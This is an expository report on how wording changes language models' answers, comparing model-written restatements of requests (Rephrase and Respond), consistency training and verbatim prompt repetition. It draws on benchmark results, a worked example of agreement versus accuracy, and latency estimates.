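# Restating requests and consistency training: two ways to stabilize how language models read what they are asked

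## Two ways to steady a model's reading of a request

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can interpret the same request in more than one way, and a small change in wording can change its interpretation. For example, someone who asks "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" expects a yes, because she was born in August, the eighth month. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, got many such questions wrong even though it could recall the birth dates of famous people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) attributed this to a weakness in using stored knowledge without writing out intermediate steps. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined the explanations GPT-4 gave in October 2023 and found a different cause. Sometimes the model took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, which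 made the answer no, since August has 31. In other replies it classed February as odd because its number of days is irregular.

A model's *reading* of a request is the task it takes the request to describe. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between reasoning to an interpretation, which settles what the problem is, and reasoning from an interpretation, which works out the answer. A wrong answer can come from either stage, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which. The model's explanation is also weak evidence, since it may not match how the model arrived at the answer. The better evidence in the "even month" case is that GPT-4's accuracy on such questions rose from 58% to 84% when it reworded each question before answering.

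### Wording, sensitivity and consistency

A *prompt* is the text that a model receives before it responds, including the user's request and any instructions from a developer. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases even though they share no words. Context can also matter, since "We met at the club" is a paraphrase of "We met at the nightclub" only if the club is a nightclub. Testing a model requires a stricter standard than ordinary talk does. A *paraphrase* of a request has to ask for exactly the same thing, because otherwise a different answer may be the right answer to a different question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question,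 Different Answers*, had a model write paraphrases, removed those that shared too many words with the original, and ran two automatic checks of meaning on the rest. They then asked people whether the remaining pairs asked the exact same thing, and people agreed that 92% to 98% of them did, depending on the dataset.

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's output or accuracy changes when only the prompt's wording changes. *Consistency* is agreement between a model's answers to different wordings of the same request, whether or not the answers are right. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews work by Errica and colleagues, who measured sensitivity and consistency separately and found that both provide information that accuracy alone does not.

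Recent models are much steadier than those of 2023, but wording still affects how well they perform. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 95.9% of instructions in their original form, 90.4% when it had to succeed on four wordings of each, and 78.4% when it had to succeed on ten related prompts, some of which altered the task slightly. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 fell from 61.6% on one prompt to 27.9% on all ten. Gu and Chen (April 2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 logic questions in five versions each. It got 98.9% of the base questions right, and all five versions right for 86.6% of them. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and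 Claude Opus 4.8, for answers of an exact length. The models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on elementary questions. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four close variants of each question correctly on all four tries.

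These numbers reflect more than sensitivity to phrasing. The variants that Kelly and colleagues used include renamed objects and rearranged pictures as well as new phrasings, and about half of the shortfall across all the models they tested came from prompts on which the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed even when the wording stayed the same. In Gu and Chen's test, simply changing the question to the passive voice left every model between 94% and 99.7%. The larger losses came from logical rewrites such as double negatives, which have the same answer as the original question but are harder to understand.

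Some of the older and more dramatic figures are due to the way answers were scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave Google's Gemma-2 model multiple-choice science questions under twelve prompt templates. When they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. They concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of the evaluation method. That holds better for averages than for single questions, since in their own check with human graders, across six datasets, answers to 27% of the questions still changed between right and wrong as the template changed. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern. Accuracy usually moved by no more than five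 points under paraphrase, but GPT-4.1 gave a mixture of right, wrong or missing answers within 21% of the paraphrase sets built from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Average accuracy stays stable because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, which doesn't help a user who asks one question once.

It is also unclear how much of the sensitivity is misreading. In the word-count experiment, all five people who judged the wordings took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as a demand for exactly N words, yet the models' compliance with it was 12 points lower than with the plain version. For nine of the models, moving the number to the end of an affirmative sentence lowered compliance by 18 points, though such a sentence is hard to misread. It seems more likely that the models understood the task but carried it out less well, particularly since GPT-5.5 ran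 with its reasoning switched off. If so, a remedy that fixes readings would help only to the extent that it also replaces an awkward wording with one the model handles better.

### Restating and training

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) divides the methods by whether they change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Inference-time methods, such as having the model restate a request, act on each request and leave the weights unchanged. Training-time methods, such as consistency training, change the weights so that the model needs no extra help later.

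Restating a request could work because a model's own earlier output affects what it writes next. The model handles text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A *restatement*, the model's own rewording of a request before it answers or acts, therefore becomes part of the text that the answer depends on. Generating its tokens also takes time.

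One instruction that Deng and colleagues tried was "Restate and elaborate on the inquiry before proceeding with a response." People do something similar when they ask "Did you mean...?", a practice Wahle traces back to Socrates. In conversation, the other person can then correct a misreading, but a user can't do this when a model restates the request and answers immediately, unless the model is set up to pause for a reply.

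A useful restatement mostly adds precision. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 instructions, produced ten variants of each, and scored a model's responses to all 132,000 prompts. They give "Check the inputs" as an example of a vague programming request, since it could mean checking the data's types or checking whether the values make sense. "Validate function parameters" is much less ambiguous. Instructions with high scores that varied little were more likely to contain technical terms and explicit directions. This association is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores are capped at 100 and a set of responses with a very high average has little room to vary. Some variants also added irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness, so they were not paraphrases. Precision also helps only if the new wording preserves the user's meaning. A restatement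 about data types would be worse than the original for someone who wanted the values checked for plausibility.

Training takes more preparation than restating requests, but less time per request. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on pairs of a prompt and a target answer, adjusting the weights to make the target's tokens more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable, so no target text is needed.

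*Consistency training* can use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make a model respond more consistently to related prompts. Supervised fine-tuning can use the model's own answer to a plainly worded request as the target for an awkwardly worded version. Reinforcement learning can reward agreement among the model's answers to several paraphrases. The related prompts can also be a plain request (the *clean prompt*) and the same request with an irrelevant or misleading cue added (the *wrapped prompt*). Consistency training is attractive because people usually do not have to write or check the answers, but for the same reason, the training signal may contain nothing that distinguishes a right reading from a wrong one.

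### Agreement and correctness

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two requests each have five paraphrases, one intended reading and one rival reading. The model answers correctly whenever it reads the request as intended, which it does for three paraphrases of request 1 and two of request 2.

Five paraphrases make ten pairs. On request 1, the three intended readings form three agreeing pairs and the two rival readings form one more, so agreement is 40%. Request 2 has two intended readings and three rival ones, so its agreement is also 40%. Accuracy is 60% on request 1 and 40% on request 2, which averages 50%. Suppose a procedure then changes every answer to the majority reading for that request.

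| | Paraphrases the model reads as intended | Accuracy before | Agreement before | Accuracy after | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Request 2 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Mean | | 50% | 40% | 50% | 100% |

The model is now perfectly consistent, but it is right exactly as often as before. The change makes things worse for request 2, because a user who got a bad answer used to have some chance of getting a better one by rephrasing, and now no paraphrase works.

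Jiang and Zhai give formulas for the general case. For answers that are either right or wrong, let R be the share of pairs in which both are right, D the share in which both are wrong, and U the share in which one is right and one is wrong, so that the three add up to 1. Agreement is R + D, and accuracy is R + U/2. In the example, the two requests have 20 pairs in total, of which 4 are both right, 4 are both wrong and 12 are split. Settling on the majority answer makes 6 of the split pairs both right and the other 6 both wrong. By the two formulas, the change in accuracy is half the rise in R minus half the rise in D, so more agreement improves accuracy only if R rises more than D.

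Taking the majority result helps where a model is already right more often than not, and real models show both gains and losses in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues calculated what accuracy would be if each question were given the most common result across its wordings, with all wrong answers counted as one result. For GPT-4.1, this would raise average accuracy from 89.7% to 93.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 73.7% to 75.1% on TruthfulQA. For the much weaker LLaMA-3.1 8B, it would lower accuracy on TruthfulQA from 28.8% to 26.8%.

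Longer reasoning can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of people standing in line, in matched versions such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy", and asked about the two people at the ends. For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, agreement between versions was 79.2% with no *chain of thought* (intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer) and 99.4% at the highest reasoning setting, and accuracy rose too. With 2,048 people, a low reasoning setting raised agreement from 60.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy on the reworded version fell from 67.5% to 53.0%. Unusable answers may explain part of this gap, because they lower accuracy but are excluded from the agreement figure. But after a correction for the agreement that a bias towards "yes" or "no" would produce by itself, agreement was only 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

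Restating carries a similar risk, even though it doesn't change the weights. Faghih and colleagues also had models write several paraphrases of a factual question and then answer with those in view. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8% correct, with its share of wrong answers almost unchanged. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. In this report, *lock-in* means a wrong reading that later steps or later training build on without rechecking. It can last for the rest of a conversation after a bad restatement, but bad consistency training puts it in the weights, where it also affects later users.

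## Rephrase and Respond: GPT-4 rewords the question before answering

In November 2023, Deng and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed Rephrase and Respond (RaR) as a remedy for misreadings like the one about Mother Teresa's birth month. They add one sentence after the question, "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond", and the model writes its own version of the question and answers it in the same reply. The method needs no training or worked examples.

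Two months earlier, Mekala, Razeghi and Singh (2023) had shown in *EchoPrompt* that models solved more arithmetic and reading problems if they first repeated or reworded the question. Deng and colleagues added an explanation. They argued that models, like people, bring their own frames of thought to a message, so a question that seems clear to its writer can mean something else to a model. If they are right, restating should help most when a question is ambiguous and do little when it is clear.

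### One prompt or two

In the two-step version, a first model receives the question with an instruction to "rephrase and expand it to help you do better answering" and to keep all the original information. A second model then receives both the original question and the restatement, followed by "Use your answer for the rephrased question to answer the original question." The two models can be the same or different, so a strong model can reword questions for a weak one. Because it has the original question, the second model has some chance of detecting a bad restatement, although its instruction is to rely on the restatement.

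In symbols, let x be the question, z the instruction to rephrase, x′ the restatement and y the answer. In the one-step version, a single model p produces both parts, and the probability of a given reply is

p(x′, y | x, z) = p(x′ | x, z) × p(y | x, z, x′)

where the bar means "given". In the two-step version, x′ comes from p₁(x′ | x, z) and the answer from p₂(y | x, x′). In this notation, a chain-of-thought reply is a series of intermediate steps s₁, s₂, …, sₘ followed by y. A RaR reply has a restatement in the place of the steps.

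Deng and colleagues explain their notation with an example that contains a misreading. The question is whether Barack Obama was born on an even day. Their sample restatement asks whether his birth *year* is an even number, and the sample answer is no. Obama was born on August 4, 1961, so the correct answer to the original question is yes. The mistake is probably theirs and not a model's, but it shows what lock-in would look like, since the answer is right for the restated question but wrong for the original.

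### What GPT-4 gained

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 in October 2023 on ten tasks of 104 to 369 questions each. In three tasks, GPT-4 had to say whether a famous person was born on an even day, in an even month or in an even year, and in a fourth, which of two people was born earlier. Allen-Zhu and Li had not released their data, so GPT-4 supplied the people and their birth dates. The other six tasks included CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In the date task, GPT-4 had to work out a date from a short description, and in the sports task, it had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. In the two last-letter tasks, it had to join the final letters of two or four names. In the coin task, it had to say whether a coin that started heads up was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. Deng and colleagues scored the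 answers by matching words and then checked the results by hand.

| Task | Questions | Plain question (%) | One-step RaR (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even day | 105 | 54.29 | 93.33 | 39 |
| Even month | 105 | 58.10 | 83.96 | 26 |
| Even year | 105 | 57.14 | 89.52 | 32 |
| Who was born earlier | 104 | 98.44 | 100 | 2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 220 | 84.09 | 85.45 | 1 |
| Dates | 369 | 69.92 | 75.88 | 6 |
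| Sports | 220 | 79.55 | 84.54 | 5 |
| Last letters, two names | 220 | 52.05 | 99.09 | 47 |
| Last letters, four names | 220 | 21.36 | 86.82 | 65 |
| Coin flip | 220 | 74.55 | 99.09 | 25 |
| Mean | | 64.95 | 89.77 | 25 |

The average rise of 25 points depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The two last-letter tasks account for 45% of the total gain, and the three questions about even dates account for another 39%. On CommonsenseQA, the improvement is three questions out of 220. Most of the tasks with large gains are short puzzles that researchers built to expose a weakness, so the average is weak evidence of how restating would affect answers to ordinary requests.

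RaR is itself a prompt, so its wording could also affect the results. Deng and colleagues tested four other versions, such as "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer." These versions averaged between 87.17% and 88.97%, close to the main prompt's 89.77%. Scores on individual tasks varied more. On four-name last letters, the alternatives scored from 75% to 85%, against 87% for the main prompt. The version that asked the model to modify the question "for clarity and detail" lowered the CommonsenseQA score to 83.33%, slightly below the score for the plain question.

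### Weaker models restate badly

"Rephrase and Respond" also tested the two-step version on GPT-3.5 and on Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with each model rewording its own questions. Both improved on most tasks, though less than GPT-4 did, and both did slightly worse on some, including sports.

Some of GPT-3.5's and Vicuna's restatements changed the question. GPT-3.5 reworded "born in an even month" as born in a month with an even number of days, the same misreading that motivated the method. It also turned a question about whether a player could plausibly have scored a touchdown into one about a "recent" game. Vicuna changed "Yesterday was April 30, 2021" to "today is April 30, 2021", which moves the answer by a day. More often, Vicuna's restatements had almost as little detail as the originals and clarified nothing. In 45 of the 220 sports questions and 21 of the 369 date questions, GPT-3.5's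 restatement included a request to rephrase the question, so the answering step produced another rewording and no answer. Deng and colleagues deleted those requests before scoring. A product that used such a model would also have to delete them.

Vicuna was more accurate when GPT-4 restated the questions than when it restated them itself. Its accuracy rose from 50.9% to 60.9% on sports, from 66.4% to 72.7% on even days, from 33.3% to 39.3% on dates and from 58.2% to 59.6% on CommonsenseQA. "Rephrase and Respond" takes this as evidence that clarifications transfer from one model to another. But some of what transferred was knowledge. GPT-4's restatement of the touchdown question mentions that Amari Cooper is known for playing football, which is most of what one needs to answer it. A clear question was also not enough when Vicuna lacked the skill to answer it. On two-name last letters, its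 accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 10.9%.

### Three rewordings of the same question

Restating a question more than once might resolve an ambiguity that remains after the first restatement. Deng and colleagues fed GPT-4's restatement back into the rewording prompt for a second and a third round, using the question "Was Abraham Lincoln born in an even day?" A person takes this to be about the day of the month, but a model might think of the day of the week or of the year. Both runs they print arrived at the day of the month, one in the first restatement and the other in the third. In the slower run, the first restatement kept the phrase "an even day", and the second changed the question to whether the day was "an even number".

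The restatements also grew longer, from eight words in the original question to 50 and 43 by the third round. Some of the added text went beyond clarification. By the third round, the second run's restatement included a request for "a comprehensive description" around Lincoln's birth date, which was not in the original question. The paper does not measure accuracy over the three rounds, and one example cannot show how often repeated rewording settles on the right sense.

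Mekala and colleagues measured accuracy in a related test, in which an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, restated a problem one or more times before reasoning through it. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 65.9% with one restatement to 63.2% with three. The model's reasoning became more repetitive with more restatements, and the researchers suspected that writing them had taken the place of solving the problem.

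### A better reading, or room to work?

The last-letter tasks show the largest gains, even though "Take the last letters of the words in 'Beth Joel' and concatenate them" has only one sensible reading. Removing ambiguity therefore does not easily explain why restating works.

The replies that Deng and colleagues print suggest a simpler cause. Asked the plain question, GPT-4 gave only a string of letters, such as "hel" for Beth Joel, and was right in two of six examples. With the one-step prompt, it restated the task and named each last letter before joining them in four of the six examples, and it got all four right. In the other two, it answered directly and got one wrong. With the two-step prompt, it named the letters in all six and made no mistakes. "Expand the question, and respond" seems to have led GPT-4 to write out its steps, and this task needs the letters spelled out one at a time.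 In the notation above, many replies were [x′, s, y] rather than [x′, y], where s is a reasoning step.

The results on the birth-date tasks are more mixed. All six of the printed answers to plain even-day questions begin with "No", and a model that always said no would be right about half the time, which is close to GPT-4's 54%. Four of the six are wrong. Two of these look like misreadings: GPT-4 described August 4 as "an even date but an odd day", and said of January 8 that people do not usually call dates even. The other two do not. GPT-4 replied that Kanye West was not born on an even day because he was born on June 8, "which is an even day", and it concluded that July 6 was odd. A model that writes "No" before the date then has to justify that answer. Some of the replies that restate the question give the date before the verdict. But GPT-4 could still make a mistake after a good restatement.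 It correctly reworded the question about Leonardo da Vinci, then answered yes and added that the 15th is an odd-numbered day.

Coin flipping supports the authors' view better. Without guidance, GPT-4 took "flips the coin" to mean a random toss. In their example, telling it to think step by step did not change that reading, so it reasoned further about the wrong problem. But the 74.55% in the table is the score after the authors added "Flip means reverse" to every question. Restating added a further 25 points after a person had already resolved the ambiguity. Some of that gain may have come from solving part of the problem in the restatement. One of the two-step restatements follows the coin "from heads to tails" after the first flip, and GPT-4 then needed only one word to finish.

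A few of the sports examples are harder to explain as hidden reasoning. GPT-4 at first rejected the sentence "Javier Zanetti earned a direct kick". After a restatement that spoke of a direct free kick in a match, it replied "Yes" with no explanation. The restatement didn't identify Zanetti or work out the answer. The clearer phrase appears to have been enough, although one example could be chance.

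Comparing restating with a plain instruction to reason would help separate the two explanations. Deng and colleagues do this with "Let's think step by step", but on two tasks that are not among the ten. In the first, GPT-4 had to supply the first character of 105 Chinese idioms. It got 34 right when asked plainly, 33 when told to think step by step and 37 with RaR, differences too small to mean much. The second used StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in which the model chooses among sentence completions, one of them irrelevant. The model avoided irrelevant options in 84.1% of replies with both the plain question and step-by-step reasoning, and in 97.7% with RaR. It declined to choose between the two relevant options, saying that the context supported neither, in 6.8% of replies to the plain question, 35.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 42.3% with RaR. So on StereoSet, restating helped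 the model avoid irrelevant options, while the reasoning instruction did not. The comparison leaves out the last-letter and even-date tasks, where the gains from RaR were largest and written reasoning is the most obvious rival explanation.

They also compare RaR with worked examples. They report that correct examples, which spell out each last letter, gave 100% accuracy on two names without any restating, matching RaR. They then corrupted the examples so that the reasoning picked out *first* letters but the final answer was still right. With four corrupted examples, GPT-4's accuracy on four names was 52.27%. When GPT-4 first reworded the examples, it repaired their reasoning, and accuracy rose to 95.45%. This result is useful for anyone who writes examples by hand, but GPT-4 was correcting a faulty demonstration, which is different from clarifying an ambiguous question. In the same experiment,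 a single corrupted example gave 78.18% on four names, against 21.36% for the question alone. This also favors the rival explanation, since even a demonstration with the wrong steps helped a great deal, perhaps because it got the model to write steps at all.

The *EchoPrompt* experiments included a condition in which the model repeated the question word for word, which cannot clarify anything. When worked examples led code-davinci-002 to repeat each question before answering, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.2% to 21.4%. Three styles of rewording gave 20.8% to 21.5%. On a set of reading questions about census data, repetition raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.9%, and rewording raised it to between 65.1% and 67.3%. Restatements did much worse without the original question. When the model saw only a version that put the question before the context, its accuracy on the census questions fell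 to 28.2%. Having two copies of the question seems to have mattered more than having a better-worded one. Mekala and colleagues said that they could not explain why, particularly where the model answered without reasoning. One of their examples suggests a reason. In a sum about coins, a model left out a girl's purchase of a drink, but included it when it repeated the question first.

### Comparisons since 2025

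Later researchers have mostly used RaR as a baseline for their own methods. In *SQuARE*, Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues at Intel Labs (2025) tested it on 200 questions from each of three factual question sets. Their own method, also called SQuARE, has a model write and answer three smaller questions before answering the main one. They used GPT-4o and two small Llama models, and gave them relevant passages and two worked examples.

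Compared with the passages alone, RaR changed the score by between −1 and +4 points across the nine combinations of model and dataset, averaging about +1.5. Chain of thought averaged +1.8 and SQuARE +4.4. RaR beat chain of thought in four of the nine combinations and lost in five. On samples of this size, two points is about four questions, so the results do not establish which of the two is better. They do show that RaR's benefit became small once the questions were ordinary factual ones and the model had the evidence. The original method uses no worked examples, and without them GPT-4o's score with RaR fell below the passages-only score on all three datasets, for example from 92.7% to 87.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. That drop is unreliable because the scoring program, which gave GPT-4o only 1.3% with chain of thought, searched for the word "answer" and often failed to find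 it when the model had no example to copy.

Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025) ran a larger test on product recommendation in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*. They gave models a person's past choices and asked them to rank ten new items, one of which the person had chosen. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model ranks that item higher within its top three. They compared 20 prompting methods with a plain prompt on five inexpensive models and 1,600 users. Deng and colleagues' rewording instruction had the best average result, a relative gain of 3.5% over the plain prompt. Verbatim repetition lowered the score by 2.4%, and a step-by-step instruction lowered it by 1.1%.

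The original paper lacks this comparison, in which rewording outperforms both alternatives. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewording on how the model reads the task. In the example reply that Kusano and colleagues print, the model restates the task, then infers the user's tastes, lists criteria and ranks all ten items with reasons. A second prompt then asks for the final ranking. The rewording instruction may simply have drawn out more useful reasoning than "Let's think step by step" did.

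They then tried the method on stronger models, with a subset of 160 users:

| Model | Plain prompt | Rewording prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.475 | 0.550 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.516 | 0.501 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.526 | 0.515 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| o3-mini | 0.552 | 0.537 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The pattern reverses Deng and colleagues' 2023 finding that the strongest model gained the most. Both patterns make sense if restating only helps a model that can reword a question faithfully but doesn't already do the useful part unprompted. Baseline behavior has also changed. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) classifies the 2023 baseline as a bare question with no constraints on the reply. GPT-4 often replied with just an answer. Given the same prompt,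 a newer model may reason first, which leaves less for any instruction to add.

The last model in the table, OpenAI's o3-mini, is a *reasoning model*, a model whose training leads it to write a long chain of thought without being told to. Its small decline could be due to chance. Kusano and colleagues ran the newer reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with only the plain prompt because they expected custom instructions to conflict with the models' own reasoning. In *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) also included o3-mini when they compared RaR with 13 other techniques on ten software tasks. They wrote ten phrasings of each technique so that results would not depend on one choice of words.

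Results with other prompts also suggest caution with newer models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 97% of 100 GSM8K problems with an elaborate prompt full of constraints, compared with 93% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-5 did better with the ordinary prompt. The elaborate prompt restricted how the model could reason and did not ask it to restate the question, so these results are only indirect evidence about RaR. There seems to be no published test of RaR on a reasoning model newer than o3-mini, and no rerun of the original ten tasks on the leading models of 2026.

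## What restating costs in time, and two cheaper substitutes

A restatement delays the answer because the model has to write it first. During *prefill*, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, as tianpan.co's *LLM Latency in Production* (2025) explains. During *decoding*, it writes the output one token at a time, so output is much slower than input. As a rule of thumb, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Latency optimization*, halving the output may cut the total delay by about half, while halving the prompt may cut it by only 1% to 5%.

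Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. A 200-token answer takes 4.0 seconds, and an 80-token restatement before it adds 1.6 seconds. This delay is the same for an answer of any length, so it increases the total time by a larger percentage when the answer is short.

| Length of answer | Answer alone | With an 80-token restatement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.2 s | 1.8 s | 800% |
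| 50 tokens | 1.0 s | 2.6 s | 160% |
| 200 tokens | 4.0 s | 5.6 s | 40% |
| 1,000 tokens | 20.0 s | 21.6 s | 8% |

Eighty tokens is a realistic estimate of how much restating adds to a reply. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a one-step RaR prompt on Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. Replies grew by an average of 80 tokens on last-letter puzzles and 97 on coin flips, though some of the added text may have been reasoning rather than restatement.

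How much of this delay a user notices depends on whether the application shows the restatement. SemiAnalysis' *Latency* separates the wait for the first token from the pauses between later ones. If the application shows the restatement as the model writes it, the first words appear as soon as before, but if it hides the restatement, the user waits another 1.6 seconds to see any text.

The two-step version cannot send its second request until the restatement is complete, which adds a trip over the network and another prefill. OpenAI advises developers to combine sequential steps into one request for this reason. But two steps may still be faster if they produce fewer tokens. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the two-step version produced 42 tokens in total on last letters, compared with 107 for one step, and 112 on coin flips, compared with 159. At 50 tokens a second, that saves 1.3 and 0.9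 seconds, which could be more than the time the second request adds. A developer could also give the rewording to a smaller, faster model, but weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna often restate badly.

### Repeating the request word for word

One way to avoid the delay is to put the extra text in the prompt, which the model can process in parallel. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, send the whole prompt twice in a row. Two precursors appeared in September 2023. RE2, from *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), adds "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question to the prompt. EchoPrompt, from Mekala and colleagues, has the model write the copy itself, so the user still has to wait for it.

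A second copy can help because most language models process text in one direction. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a model uses other tokens to build its internal representation of each token. In most language models it is *causal*, meaning that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Leviathan and colleagues built a task that makes this a handicap. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks, "What's the 25th name?" When the model first processes the names, it has no information that their positions will matter. In the second copy, the names come after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing them.

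In a prompt of L tokens, token i can attend to i tokens, counting itself. If the prompt is repeated, its duplicate at position L + i can attend to the entire first copy and the first i tokens of the second. Repetition also increases the number of token pairs the model processes from L(L + 1)/2 to 2L(2L + 1)/2. For a prompt of 100 tokens, that is an increase from 5,050 to 20,100, or about four times as many. *Just Pass Twice* (2026), which uses duplicated input to label names in text, reports that letting a trained model attend to later tokens instead fails because the resulting attention patterns are unlike those the model learned from.

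*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence for this explanation. Ok and Lee gave 21 small open models reading-comprehension questions with four answer options each. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, which was almost the same as with no passage at all. Repeating just the options after the passage raised the passage-last accuracy to 62.8%. When the passage came first but the options were blocked from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Order made almost no difference for older models whose attention runs in both directions. The models could reproduce the options about as accurately in either order, so the drop was not due to a failure to recall them.

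*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) extends the method to models that process images. Shuffling the second copy of an image worked as well as keeping it in order, which suggests that the benefit comes from a second pass over the whole image.

### How much repetition helps

Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models on seven benchmarks in February and March 2025. The models were two versions each of Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude, plus DeepSeek V3. Five of the benchmarks were standard tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics, and the other two were list tasks they designed to show the method's usefulness. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, which made ten tests per model and 70 in all.

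When the models were told not to reason, repetition won 47 of the 70 tests and lost none. The other 23 showed no significant difference. The threshold for significance was lenient enough that a method with no effect would pass it in about seven of 70 tests, but those results would be a mixture of wins and losses. The largest gain came on the 50-name task, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. The two list tasks account for only 14 of the 70 tests, so repetition won at least 33 of the other 56. Multiple-choice gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts.

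When Leviathan and colleagues lengthened the prompt with periods instead of a second copy, accuracy did not improve. Three copies often did much better than two on the list tasks, but about the same elsewhere.

Repeating the request did not make the replies longer, and in most cases it did not increase the measured delay. The exceptions were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took longer on very long requests. Leviathan and colleagues caution that network delays and server load could have affected these timings. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, going from two copies to one saves 1% to 5% of the time, so a second copy would add between 0.04 and 0.2 seconds to a four-second reply, compared with 1.6 seconds for the restatement. Repetition also keeps the format of the answer, so software that processes the answers needs no changes.

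The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned. In 28 further tests, Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. Repetition helped in 5, hurt in 1, and made no significant difference in 22. They had expected this, because a model that reasons often begins by repeating part of the request. They note that reasoning models often learn this habit during reinforcement learning. Such a model already has a second copy of the important parts, although it has to generate that copy as output tokens, so repetition is most useful where a developer has turned reasoning off to save time or money.

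### Where repetition fails

Repeating only the question helps much less than repeating the whole prompt. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, 500 questions from each of three reading datasets. They included the question one, three or five times in the prompt and found no statistically significant gain from repeating it. In their main setup the question followed the passage, so even a single copy could attend to everything and more copies had little to add. But putting the question both before and after the passage did no better, even though it should have let the model use the question while processing the passage. The causal-attention account doesn't easily explain that result, although some scores had little room to rise. GPT-4o mini scored 99% on one dataset with a single copy.

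Shaier and colleagues also had each model paraphrase the question and added the paraphrases to the prompt. This did not help either, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one dataset fell from 73% to 69% as the number of repetitions rose from one to five. They suspected the paraphrases introduced noise.

Repetition can also lower accuracy. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested full repetition on Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Google's Gemma 4 E4B also lost about a point on MMLU, while Llama 3.2-3B gained slightly. So the record of 47 wins and no losses does not hold for every model. On a test with 16,000-token prompts, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 72.3% with repetition.

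With long prompts, a second copy also adds the most computation and memory. It doubles the *KV cache*, the memory that holds a model's intermediate results on the prompt, and roughly quadruples the work of attention, while other parts of the computation only double. On Widjaja and colleagues' benchmark prompts, which averaged 236 tokens, total prefill work about doubled, from 1.5 to 3.1 trillion operations. A provider that charges by the token will also bill for the second copy.

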